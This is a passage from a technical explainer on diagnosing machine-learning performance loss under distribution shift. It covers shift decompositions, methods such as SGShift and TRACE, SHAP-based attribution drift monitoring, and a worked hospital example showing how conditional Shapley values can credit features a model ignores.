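Each term suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, reweighting the existing training data and retraining may be enough. A large second term may require new labels or new features, and a large third term may require data on the unfamiliar cases. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

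The weights come from a domain classifier, which estimates the probability that a case came from production rather than the reference data. When the two samples are the same size, each case's weight is proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the other sample. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the method avoids the very large weights that ordinary importance weighting gives to rare groups.

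Children would not appear in the shared distribution, so their whole effect would be counted in the third term, even if the disease also worked differently in them. If the two populations had no kinds of case in common, the decomposition would not be valid. The method needs labelled cases from both periods, though only enough from production to evaluate the model. It does not require a causal graph. It works only for a loss that averages over cases, so it cannot be used with F1.

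Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. The concept-shift term was 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 1, and the two covariate-shift terms were 0.8 and 1.4 points. The concept shift arose because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland have more of it on average, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

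A large concept-shift term can therefore come from an unrecorded variable whose distribution has changed, or from a pipeline fault such as the failed join at the streaming service.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to everyone. The third term accounted for 17.2 points of the lost accuracy and the other two for almost none, as expected when the training data has no older people. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented younger ones, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

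The split also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. One used ordinary training, and the other used a method that pushes a network to form internal features that look the same in both periods. The researchers applied the decomposition to each network's internal features instead of the images. The ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, all to covariate shift. The adapted network lost nearly as much in total, with 1.7 points due to covariate shift and 5.3 to concept shift. Its features looked alike in both periods but no longer had the same relation to the label.

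### From kinds of shift to single variables

"Covariate shift" is a vague diagnosis for a model with dozens of inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides the loss of accuracy by kind of shift and then scores each variable. The analyst sorts the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and other variables Z, such as diagnoses. The first stage replaces P(W), then P(Z|W), then P(Y|W, Z) with their production versions, always in that order, so for the hospital the mix changes first.

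The 9.5-point rise now has several divisions, all with correct arithmetic:

| How the rise is divided | Age mix | New strain |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first, as Feng and colleagues do | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Strain first | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Shared distribution, as Cai and colleagues do | 6.3 | 3.2 |

The shares differ because each method measures the strain's effect in a different population. The strain adds 10 points to the error on older patients, who make up 50% of patients in the first row, 20% in the second, 35% on average in the third and 32% in the fourth. Readers can't tell which population was used if a report gives the shares without naming the method.

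The second stage estimates how much of the change in error each variable in Z explains. Feng and colleagues do not require a causal graph, so they have to assume what a shift in only some of the variables would look like. For covariate shift, they assume that a chosen set s of variables takes its production distribution and the remaining variables depend on s as they did before. For concept shift, they assume that a patient's new risk depends only on the old risk, the baseline variables and the variables in s.

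They then check how well each guess fits. Let Δ be the actual change in error for one kind of patient, and Δ_s the change that the guess implies. The value of the set s is

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²],

which is 1 if the guess explains the change for every kind of patient. The Shapley formula turns these values into a score for each variable. The scores are shares of explained variation, so they are not percentage points of lost accuracy.

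Checking the fit can help avoid blaming the wrong variable. In one simulation, a variable Z₁ influenced another, Z₂, and only the distribution of Z₁ had changed. Methods that scored a guess by its effect on average performance ranked Z₂ higher, although the guess behind that score was wrong. Feng and colleagues' method ranked Z₁ higher. It still needs a reasonable guess among the candidates, labelled data from both populations, and enough overlap between them. It also gives confidence intervals for its estimates, which matters because labels from production are usually few.

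In one real case, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days had an accuracy of 70% on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure. Covariate shift accounted for most of the drop. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages helped little. The decomposition gave the highest scores to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

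The other model predicted whether people had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of concept shift. Annual income had by far the highest score. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this, since the same income buys more in one state than in the other.

### How often concept shift is to blame

These two cases point in opposite directions. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) cites a study by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023, later revised) as evidence that concept shift is the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. That study used tabular data, and Feng and colleagues' readmission model is a tabular counterexample, though a single case can't refute a pattern found across many datasets.

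The pattern also depends on what data the tables contain. When education was missing, the move from West Virginia to Maryland was mostly concept shift, and adding that column removed the drop in accuracy. Datasets with few columns tend to show concept shift for this reason, so the number of cases found depends on which columns the datasets include as well as on real differences in the world.

In three health datasets, Lyu and colleagues found that reweighting the data for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and reweighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. They conclude that neither shift alone explains the losses. But they suspect that the samples were too small for reweighting for covariate shift to work well, so the 15% is a poor guide to how much that shift contributed.

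### Finding the features behind a concept shift

Lyu and colleagues' method, SGShift, looks for the features whose relation to the label has changed. A common approach, which Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong also took, is to train one model on each population and look for patterns in the difference between their predictions. Each model brings its own errors, however, and a good second model needs many production labels. SGShift keeps the old model and learns only a correction to it. For a yes-or-no label, the corrected prediction in log-odds is

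h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_p x_p,

where h(x) is the old model's prediction and the other terms are the correction. The method chooses the coefficients δ to minimise

average loss on production cases + λ (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_p|).

The second part is a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. The features that keep a non-zero coefficient are the ones that may explain the loss of accuracy. If the new strain made the hospital's model miss cases among older patients, the correction would raise the predicted risk for them and leave it unchanged for younger patients.

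The method needs the old model and labelled production cases, but no causal graph. It assumes that a correction with few features is close to the truth. If *a* of the *K* true coefficients are nonzero and there are *m* production cases, the total squared error of the estimated coefficients shrinks in proportion to *a* · log(*K*)/*m* under standard conditions. The number of labels needed therefore grows with the number of changed features, but only slowly with the total number of features.

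A feature can also be flagged as changed because the old model never handled it well. One variant fits a correction common to both populations and counts only the further correction needed in production, which requires labelled reference cases too. Another variant guards against chance findings with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no connection of their own to the label. A feature counts as changed only if it does clearly better than its copy.

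To test SGShift, Lyu and colleagues took the three health datasets and changed the relation between the label and a few randomly chosen features. They then measured how well each method ranked the changed features above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The knockoff variant averaged between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and type of model, while the best competing method averaged between 0.76 and 0.83. The knockoff variant also did well when more than 60% of the features had changed, which breaks its assumption that the correction is small. On one dataset, 100 production cases were enough to find over half of the changed features while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

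In real data the true changes are unknown, so the researchers measured how much performance the correction restored. They found 87 cases in which an income model trained on census data from one state did worse in another. In every case, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in many cases it needed fewer than 5% of them. Small corrections therefore often work, but the features they use didn't necessarily cause the loss. A correction can improve predictions by using a recorded feature that stands in for a missing one, as marital status or age might partly stand in for education.

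The researchers also compared COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant appeared, using a model that predicts hospital admission. The leading candidate for what reduced the accuracy was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly associated with admission. This is consistent with Omicron infecting lung cells less readily than the Delta variant did. The researchers checked the medical literature after seeing the result, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the tests with planted changes.

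### Measurements over time

A patient's heart rate over two days can become more erratic while its average stays the same. *Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) attributes lost performance to changes of this kind. It reduces each series of measurements to properties such as its average, trend, dominant frequency, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes, and puts these in one table with fixed facts such as the patient's age.

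To score a property S, they balance the two populations on everything except S and measure the gap in loss that remains:

Attr(S) = E[R_prod(X_−S) − R_ref(X_−S)].

X_−S is all the other properties, and R is the average loss among cases with the same values for those properties. If S is empty, the populations are balanced on every property, and the remaining gap comes from concept shift or missing information, such as differences in living habits between regions.

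A property's score can include loss that something else caused, so the scores are not shares of a total. Suppose the hospital has equal samples from both periods and records only age. Without age, there is nothing to balance, so age gets a score of 9.5 points. Balancing on age leaves 3.5 points, because 35% of the pooled patients are older and the strain adds 10 points to their error rate. The 9.5 points for age therefore include 3.5 caused by the strain. Liu and colleagues want to measure the effect of one property with the others held constant, and they consider a full Shapley calculation unnecessary for that purpose.

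The method needs labelled cases from both populations but no causal graph. The populations must overlap on the properties that the analyst balances, and those properties must capture whatever drives the model's errors. Liu and colleagues check the second condition by training another model to predict the size of each error from the properties alone. If that model predicts badly, the list of properties is missing something. Their estimator combines predictions of the loss with a domain classifier and is "doubly robust", meaning that it remains accurate in large samples if either part is right. In four health-care case studies, they used the framework to identify where a model is reliable and to guide model changes and further data collection.

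### When the model changes too

So far the model has stayed the same while the data changed. Replacing a model raises a related question. Suppose Hospital A has an imaging model, and engineers train a new version on pictures from Hospital B's newer scanners. The new version may do worse on Hospital A's patients even though nothing about them has changed. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, bound the size of that change:

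|R_A(new) − R_A(old)| ≤ G_old + G_new + D + S.

- G_old is the gap between the old model's loss on its training sample and its loss on Hospital A's patients in general.
- G_new is the same gap for the new model at Hospital B.
- D is the difference between the two models' losses, each on its own training sample. It has a further bound with one part for the change in data and one for the change in model.
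- S is the difference between the new model's losses at the two hospitals.

Anjidani and colleagues estimate S by multiplying the distance between the two hospitals' inputs by the new model's sensitivity, which is the most its loss can change when an input moves by one unit. The method needs both models and labelled samples from both hospitals. It assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't apply if the same picture calls for a different diagnosis at Hospital B. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the sensitivity is finite.

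The four terms add up to an upper limit on the change in loss, so they can't be read as shares of that change. If they come to 1, 1, 3 and 5 points, the loss at Hospital A has changed by at most 10 points, and it may have fallen or stayed the same. Even the largest term may have had no net effect, because another may have cancelled it. The true sensitivity is impractical to compute, so Anjidani and colleagues use a high percentile of the values they observe, such as the 99th. If that value is lower than the true sensitivity, the bound can fail.

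The terms are more useful as a warning that an update may do harm. On simulated and image data, a score combining the change in the model's outputs with the distance between the inputs correlated strongly with the true change in loss. On the image data, it also ranked potentially harmful updates reliably. An engineer could use such a score to decide which updates to hold back, then run both models on labelled cases from Hospital A to measure the change directly. If the new model is worse, a large difference between the two models' outputs points to unstable retraining, while a large distance between the inputs suggests that Hospital B's pictures are too unlike Hospital A's.

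## Tracing changed predictions to input features

Engineers need production labels to divide a loss of accuracy among its causes, but they often have to start investigating before any arrive. They can still run the model on any inputs they choose and see how its output changes. Feature attribution methods do this to score how much each input feature contributed to the output.

### Attributing one prediction

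Suppose a model at the made-up hospital estimates the risk of a disease from two features, age group and a blood marker:

| | Marker normal | Marker raised |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 5% | 25% |
| Older patient | 10% | 50% |

As before, 80% of the reference patients are younger, and the marker is raised in 10% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. The model's average prediction for the reference patients is 12.4%. It predicts 50% for an older patient with a raised marker, and the task is to split the extra 37.6 points between age and the marker.

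SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley formula from the previous section, with the features as players. The value of a set of features is the model's output when only those features are known. A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from the reference data and averages the results. Since 20% of reference patients have a raised marker, knowing only that the patient is older gives

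0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

Knowing only that the marker is raised gives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. Averaging over the two orders gives

- age: ½(18 − 12.4) + ½(50 − 30) = 12.8 points
- marker: ½(30 − 12.4) + ½(50 − 18) = 24.8 points

and the two add up to 37.6.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, describe the popular alternative of replacing the unknown features with values from one fixed baseline. If the baseline is a younger patient with a normal marker, age gets 15 points and the marker gets 30. These add up to 45 because the prediction is now compared with the baseline's 5% instead of the average. An attribution therefore means little unless the analyst states the baseline.

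Simple perturbation methods skip the averaging and change one feature at a time. Replacing "older" with "younger" lowers this patient's risk by 25 points, and replacing "raised" with "normal" lowers it by 40. These scores add up to 65 points, more than the 45-point drop from replacing both features, because each score includes the joint effect. Perturbation takes less computation than an exact Shapley calculation because it needs only one extra run of the model per feature, while the Shapley calculation covers every combination of features.

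For images, researchers often use gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.002, that pixel's slope is 0.2. A single backward pass through a neural network can compute all the slopes, and plotting them over the picture gives a heat map. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes. When the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the pixels may barely affect it, so even the pixels most responsible for the prediction can have slopes near zero.

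### Three totals to divide

Attribution methods can divide up different totals, and the choice of total determines what the scores mean:

- *One prediction.* The total is the gap between a patient's prediction and a baseline. The scores explain why the model gave this patient 50%.
- *A change in the average prediction.* If the hospital's mix moves to half younger and half older patients, the average prediction rises from 12.4% to 20.5%. The scores explain why the model now reports more risk.
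- *A change in estimated performance.* The total is the change in the model's loss. Calculating it requires labels, or an assumption that stands in for them.

A higher average prediction does not necessarily mean more errors. If the disease is more common in older patients, the model's average predicted risk should rise when more of them arrive.

### Attribution drift as an alarm

Attribution drift is a change over time in the distribution or ranking of a model's feature attributions. To monitor it, engineers compute attributions for many cases, combine them into one score per feature, and compare the scores with those from the reference data. According to Decker and colleagues, Amazon and Google have described attribution drift as a sign of possible trouble.

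Amazon's tool, SageMaker Clarify, compares rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula, which comes from the evaluation of search engines and goes by the name of normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let a(f) be the attribution of feature f in the training data. The tool sorts the features by their attribution in production and computes

DCG = Σ a(feature in position i) / log₂(i + 1).

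Clarify then divides by the same sum with the features in their training order. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

Take three features with training attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that the top two change places in production. The calculation is

(0.3/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2) / (0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2) = 0.715 / 0.789 = 0.906.

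The model now depends most on a different feature, but the score is above 0.90, so the alarm doesn't go off. Reversing the whole order would lower the score to 0.81 and trigger the alarm. The example in Amazon's documentation is also a full reversal. In a college admissions model, the attribution of test score falls from 0.70 to 0.10 and that of grade average from 0.50 to 0.20, while that of class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70. The NDCG is 0.69.

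The formula uses the production attributions only to sort the features, so a change in their size affects the score only if it changes their order. Suppose the made-up hospital measures each feature's importance by its average absolute SHAP value. When the patient mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, age's importance rises from 3.8 to 6.0 points and the marker's from 8.6 to 12.1. The marker still ranks first, so the NDCG is exactly 1.

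AWS closed Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

### Finding corrupted features at Meta

Attributions may be more useful once an engineer knows that something is wrong. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Meta's advertising models, which predict how likely a user is to engage with an item. Hundreds of pipelines supply the features, and the models keep training on new data, so one corrupted feature can do lasting damage. If it inflates a prediction, the platform shows an item few people want, and the resulting label goes into the next round of training.

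The system's trigger does use labels. Meta compares the number of engagements the model predicted with the number that occurred, and a ratio far from 1 starts an investigation. The search for the responsible feature then works on unlabelled examples:

1. Engineers sample examples from the time of the anomaly and from a control period. They found that the same hour on the previous day made a better control than the previous hour, because it reduced the noise from daily cycles.
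2. They load a copy of the model that trained on neither sample and run it on separate hardware, to rule out faults in the live servers.
3. For each example, they replace one feature at a time with a fixed default value and record the change in the prediction.
4. They combine these changes into one importance score per feature.
5. They rank the features by how far their importance has moved since the control period, and an expert investigates the top 30.

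In step 3, the score for a case that the model counts as a likely engagement is log(p̃/p), where p is the original prediction and p̃ the prediction after the replacement. If the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is log(0.5) = −0.69. For the other cases, the formula uses 1 − p̃ and 1 − p. In step 4, a feature's importance is

(share of examples with a non-zero score) × (median size of the non-zero scores).

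The default is the value the model receives in training when a feature is missing. When a pipeline stops delivering a feature, the model already receives the default, so replacing the feature with it changes nothing and the feature's importance falls to zero. Vishnampet and colleagues acknowledge that, because the signs of the scores are ignored, a feature whose effect reversed without changing size could go undetected, but they consider this uncommon.

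The tests compared the attribution ranking with one based on the change in each feature's correlation with the prediction, which needs no extra runs of the model. They covered 11 cases of corruption, ten simulated and one based on a real incident. Attribution put 68% of the corrupted features in the top 30, compared with 35% for correlation. It found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while correlation did so in half. The models have around 1,000 features, so a random list of 30 would include about 3% of the corrupted ones.

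The two recall figures cover slightly different cases, because correlation could not be used on the case from the real incident. On the ten cases that both methods attempted, attribution found 13 of the 20 corrupted features and correlation found 7. Correlation did better on one of these cases, in which half the values of three random features were missing. It found all three features, and attribution found one. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often correlation would do better.

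Most of the features that attribution missed had mattered little to the model beforehand, so losing them hardly changed their importance. Such a feature could still rise to the top if its values became extreme. In the case based on a real incident, an encoding error made two features about 30,000 times larger after decoding. Their importance rose from 0.003 to 0.63 and from 0.008 to 1.18, putting them in the top two places. The engineers then added a normalization step to the model to limit the effect of such errors.

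Vishnampet and colleagues also ran the system continuously as an alarm. Few of its alerts pointed to corrupted features, because feature importance also shifts when users' behaviour changes. They still kept the continuous scores, since having them ready shortens an investigation.

### Training a classifier on attributions

A domain classifier is trained to distinguish reference inputs from production inputs. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), describes one trained on the model's attributions instead. It detects explanation shift, which is a difference between the distributions of attributions. Mougan and four colleagues introduced this idea in a workshop paper, *Explanation Shift* (2022). The method computes SHAP values for held-out reference cases and for production cases, then trains a classifier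 to separate the two sets. The classifier's AUC on further cases measures the shift, from 0.5 for no detectable difference to 1 for complete separation.

The detector improves on input tests by ignoring features that the model doesn't use. In one simulation, Mougan Navarro shifted the average of an input unrelated to the label. A test on that input detected the change, while tests on the attributions and predictions did not.

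The detector can also pick up changes in how features vary together. For example, a model might predict the product x₁x₂ of two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Knowing only one input gives an expected product of zero, so the Shapley formula gives each feature half the product, x₁x₂/2. If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2 while each input keeps its own distribution, the average product rises from 0 to 0.2 and the average attribution from 0 to 0.1. Mougan Navarro ran this experiment with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 50,000 cases from each period. KS tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs, and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both attributions.

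Attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions doesn't. Suppose a model adds two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and the features then swap ranges. The sums have the same distribution, but each feature now contributes what the other used to.

A second set of experiments compared several monitors as a shift grew. In one, the correlation between two inputs rose. In the other, an income model trained without a certain ethnic group met a growing share of its members. The figures are correlations between each monitor's score and the size of the shift:

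| Monitor | Inputs become correlated | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| NDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The classifier on attributions did well throughout, and far better than NDCG. But when the new group appeared, a plain KS test on the inputs did just as well. The low score for the classifier on inputs in the first experiment may also exaggerate the new method's advantage. Mougan Navarro's detector was a logistic regression, a type of classifier that responds to changes in averages. If the classifier on inputs was also a logistic regression, it could not have detected a change in correlation alone, though a more flexible classifier might have.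 The figures in the table measure how steadily a monitor's score rises with the shift, not whether the model is making more errors.

The detector also helps identify what has changed, because its coefficients indicate which attributions differ. Mougan Navarro trained income models on California census data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from every state. The shift was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, mainly because of differences in the attributions for place of birth. For a model of commuting times, the shift was largest in Kansas. The result depends on the model as well as the data. On one dataset with a new group, decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift, while more complex models showed more.

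### Explaining a change in the average prediction

When a bank's model starts approving more loans, the bank will want to know which change in its applicants is responsible. Comparing each feature's average SHAP value between the two periods correctly describes how the model arrived at higher predictions, but it doesn't necessarily identify that change. At the made-up hospital, only the ages changed, with the mix moving from 80/20 to 50/50. The average prediction rose by 8.1 points, of which the SHAP comparison attributed 3.6 to age and 4.5 to the marker.

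*DriftGuard* (2026), on supply-chain forecasting, is one of the works that read more into such differences. It claims that changes in SHAP values can identify the root causes of drift. At this hospital, this method would attribute more than half of the change to a blood marker whose relation to age stayed the same.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, attribute the change to *subgroup conditional probabilities* instead. A subgroup conditional probability is the share of one group that also belongs to a smaller group, such as the share of older patients with a raised marker. They take the groups from a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The hospital's model can be written as a tree that asks about age first and then about the marker. Its average prediction depends on three probabilities:

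- the share of patients who are older
- the share of younger patients with a raised marker
- the share of older patients with a raised marker

The method switches these probabilities from their reference values to their production values in every order and averages the effects. If only the ages have changed, it attributes all 8.1 points to the first probability. Suppose the share of older patients with the marker also rises from 60% to 70%. The average prediction then reaches 22.5%, a rise of 10.1 points. Changing the ages adds 8.1 points if it comes first and 9.3 if it comes second, so the method attributes the average, 8.7 points, to the ages and the remaining 1.4 to the marker's rise among older patients.

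But the answer depends on the tree's structure. A tree that splits on the marker first gives the same predictions for every patient but uses different probabilities. When only the ages change, the analysis of that tree would attribute 5.6 of the 8.1 points to the larger share of patients with a raised marker, and the rest to the larger shares of older people among patients with a raised marker and among those without. Bewley and colleagues warn that each score depends on the other factors in the analysis, and recommend always presenting all the scores together.

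For a model that combines many trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately. The combined model's average prediction can also change within a tree's final groups, so they assign that part of the change to an "unexplained" factor and choose the tree where it is smallest. In a model of breast tumours with 100 trees, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. Using the best tree, they attributed most of a 25-point fall in predicted malignancy to a larger share of samples with few normal nucleoli (small bodies inside the cell nucleus). They couldn't tell from the data whether the tumours were different or the testing had changed.

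One method for neural networks grows a surrogate tree whose final groups keep roughly the same average prediction in both periods. On a diabetes dataset, a surrogate grown in the standard way left 73% of the change unexplained, while one grown with this method left 8.1%. *FMMO* (2026) also pairs SHAP with a surrogate model, to capture population-wide interactions that averages of single-case attributions can miss.

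The main test used 250 shifts between states and years in United States census data, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and commuting time. Each explanation used seven probabilities and, for every type of model, left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. Bewley and colleagues also checked the scores by reweighting the data to change one probability at a time. The median correlation between the scores and the resulting average predictions was above 0.998. They adapted two rival methods based on optimal transport to the task and checked them by moving data points instead. The median correlations for these methods were 0.875 and 0.755.

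All the models in the test had trained on data from both sides of the shift, which a newly shifted deployment would not have. A small unexplained share means only that the chosen probabilities account numerically for most of the change. A surrogate tree can give a high score to a feature that the original model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

### Attributing an estimated loss

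Decker and colleagues go further by dividing an estimated change in performance among the input features, without using production labels. Their method, explanatory performance estimation, uses optimal transport to borrow labels from matching reference cases, as Leest and colleagues did for the churn models. It then measures the loss as each feature moves from its reference value to its production value, and applies the Shapley formula to the results.

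Suppose a production patient has a temperature of 38.5°C and a white-cell count of zero, because the laboratory feed has failed. The matching reference patient had a temperature of 39°C, a high count and sepsis, so the method assumes sepsis here too. The loss is the squared gap between the predicted risk and 1:

| Values from production | Predicted risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0.04 |
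| Temperature only | 70% | 0.09 |
| White-cell count only | 40% | 0.36 |
| Both | 20% | 0.64 |

Of the 0.60 increase in loss, the Shapley formula attributes 0.435 to the white-cell count and 0.165 to temperature.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the borrowed labels. Decker and colleagues prove that if the chance of any label differs by at most ε between a production case and its partner, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. With ε = 0.05, the estimate could be off by as much as 10 points, more than twice the rise in error when the hospital's ages changed. Borrowing labels is suitable when the shift comes from a dirty camera lens or a broken feed, but not when people's behaviour has really changed.

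A variant avoids borrowed labels by dividing the model's uncertainty, instead of its loss, among the input features. It assumes that a model's uncertainty rises when its accuracy falls, so it would miss confident mistakes.

The tests on images were favourable. Decker and colleagues added noise, fog, scratches and similar damage to four sets of small images, so they knew what each image looked like undamaged. They then measured the correlation between the scores for groups of pixels and how much repairing those pixels reduced the model's loss. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. When they instead scored pixels by how much the damage changed their ordinary SHAP values, which is close to what attribution monitors do, the correlation never exceeded 0.32 and was usually near zero.

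They also deleted the highest-scoring 5% of pixels from each image and retrained the models. This removed 80% of the harm from the damage on pictures of clothing and 4% on chest X-rays.

Results on tabular data were much weaker. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the column's score with the true effect on each case. Seven of the eight correlations were 0.12 or lower, and the eighth was 0.43. The other methods mostly did worse, but a correlation of 0.12 is too weak to guide a repair.

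### A changed answer leaves attributions unchanged

An attribution for a prediction depends on the model f, the input x and the baseline. If these stay the same, so does the attribution, even if the correct label changes. The new strain at the made-up hospital doesn't alter the records, so the distribution of every SHAP value stays the same. NDCG stays at 1, and a classifier trained on the attributions does no better than chance. Explanatory performance estimation would also miss the change, because it uses labels from before the strain appeared. Mougan Navarro acknowledges that concept shift can't be detected this way without labels.

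Attributions can help investigate concept shift when labels are available. Mougan Navarro simulated such a shift by changing the label from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂² (plus noise) while keeping the input distribution the same. A model trained on the old labels and another trained on the new ones gave predictions with the same distribution, but their attributions differed. Once the hospital had labelled enough recent cases, it could train a new model on them and compare its attributions with the old model's. The labels would already show that the old model's error had risen, and the comparison could suggest which features now relate differently to the disease.

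## Why a feature attribution can name the wrong cause

A feature can receive a high attribution even if the model ignores it, and a feature the model does use can change without causing errors. Suppose an X-ray model has begun to make more errors, and an engineer finds that the metal token on the scans has a high attribution and that the tokens have changed since last month. The model may still not rely on the token, and even if it does, the new tokens may not have caused the errors.

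### Two features that always agree

Suppose the made-up hospital trains a pneumonia model on scans from two clinics. All the patients at one clinic have a shadow on the lung, and the staff there put a metal token on every scan. None of the patients at the other clinic has a shadow, and the staff there use no tokens. Let x₁ be 1 if a scan has a shadow and x₂ be 1 if it has a token. Half the reference scans are then (1, 1) and half are (0, 0). The model uses only the shadow, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. (*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a more general version, in which the two features agree with some probability p.)

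The model returns 1 for a scan with both features. Its average output is 0.5, so the attribution divides the remaining 0.5 between the shadow and the token. The split depends on how the analyst fills in the features treated as unknown.

*Interventional* Shapley values draw the unknown features from all the reference data, whatever the known features x_S are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Knowing that there is a shadow gives 1. Knowing only that there is a token gives 0.5, because half of all reference scans have a shadow. Averaging over the two orders gives

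- shadow: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- token: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

*Conditional* Shapley values draw the unknown features only from reference cases that match the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Every reference scan with a token also has a shadow, so knowing about the token now gives 1, and the result is

- shadow: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
- token: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

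The token gets half the credit for a prediction that it cannot affect.

A model that used only the token would return the same output on each reference scan, as would one that required both features or one that accepted either. The table gives the Shapley values for all four models on a scan with both features, and their outputs on two kinds of scan missing from the reference data.

| Model uses | Interventional values (shadow, token) | Conditional values (shadow, token) | Output: shadow, no token | Output: token, no shadow |
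|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Token only | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Both required | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Either enough | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional values are the same for all four models. Interventional values identify the model that uses only the shadow and the one that uses only the token, but they don't distinguish the model that requires both from the one that needs either, even when they are also computed for the (0, 0) scans. That difference shows only when the model runs on scans with just the shadow or just the token, either because the two stop occurring together in production or because somebody tests the model on such scans.

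Suppose the first clinic stops using tokens in the same month that a new strain makes the shadow a less reliable sign of pneumonia, so the shadow-only model makes more errors. An engineer using conditional values would see an attribution of 0.25 for the token, which is now missing from every scan. The engineer would then blame the token's removal for the errors, even though putting the tokens back would not change any prediction.

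### Which inputs to average over

The earlier SHAP calculation for the older patient with a raised marker was interventional, and it attributed 12.8 points to age and 24.8 to the marker. The conditional version gives 15.8 and 21.8. A raised marker is more common among older patients, so this version attributes part of the marker's effect to age.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to use interventional or conditional Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost all uses, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommended conditional values for risk management. Interventional values require running the model on combinations of features that never occur, and they thought this produced implausibly large attributions for highly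 correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both kinds of values.

According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), whether to use conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone studying a disease may want them, because a gene that the model ignores can still carry information about the disease through its correlation with genes the model uses. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) cites a blood-cancer example in which conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs to know which features the model uses, and conditional values can't distinguish those from features it ignores.

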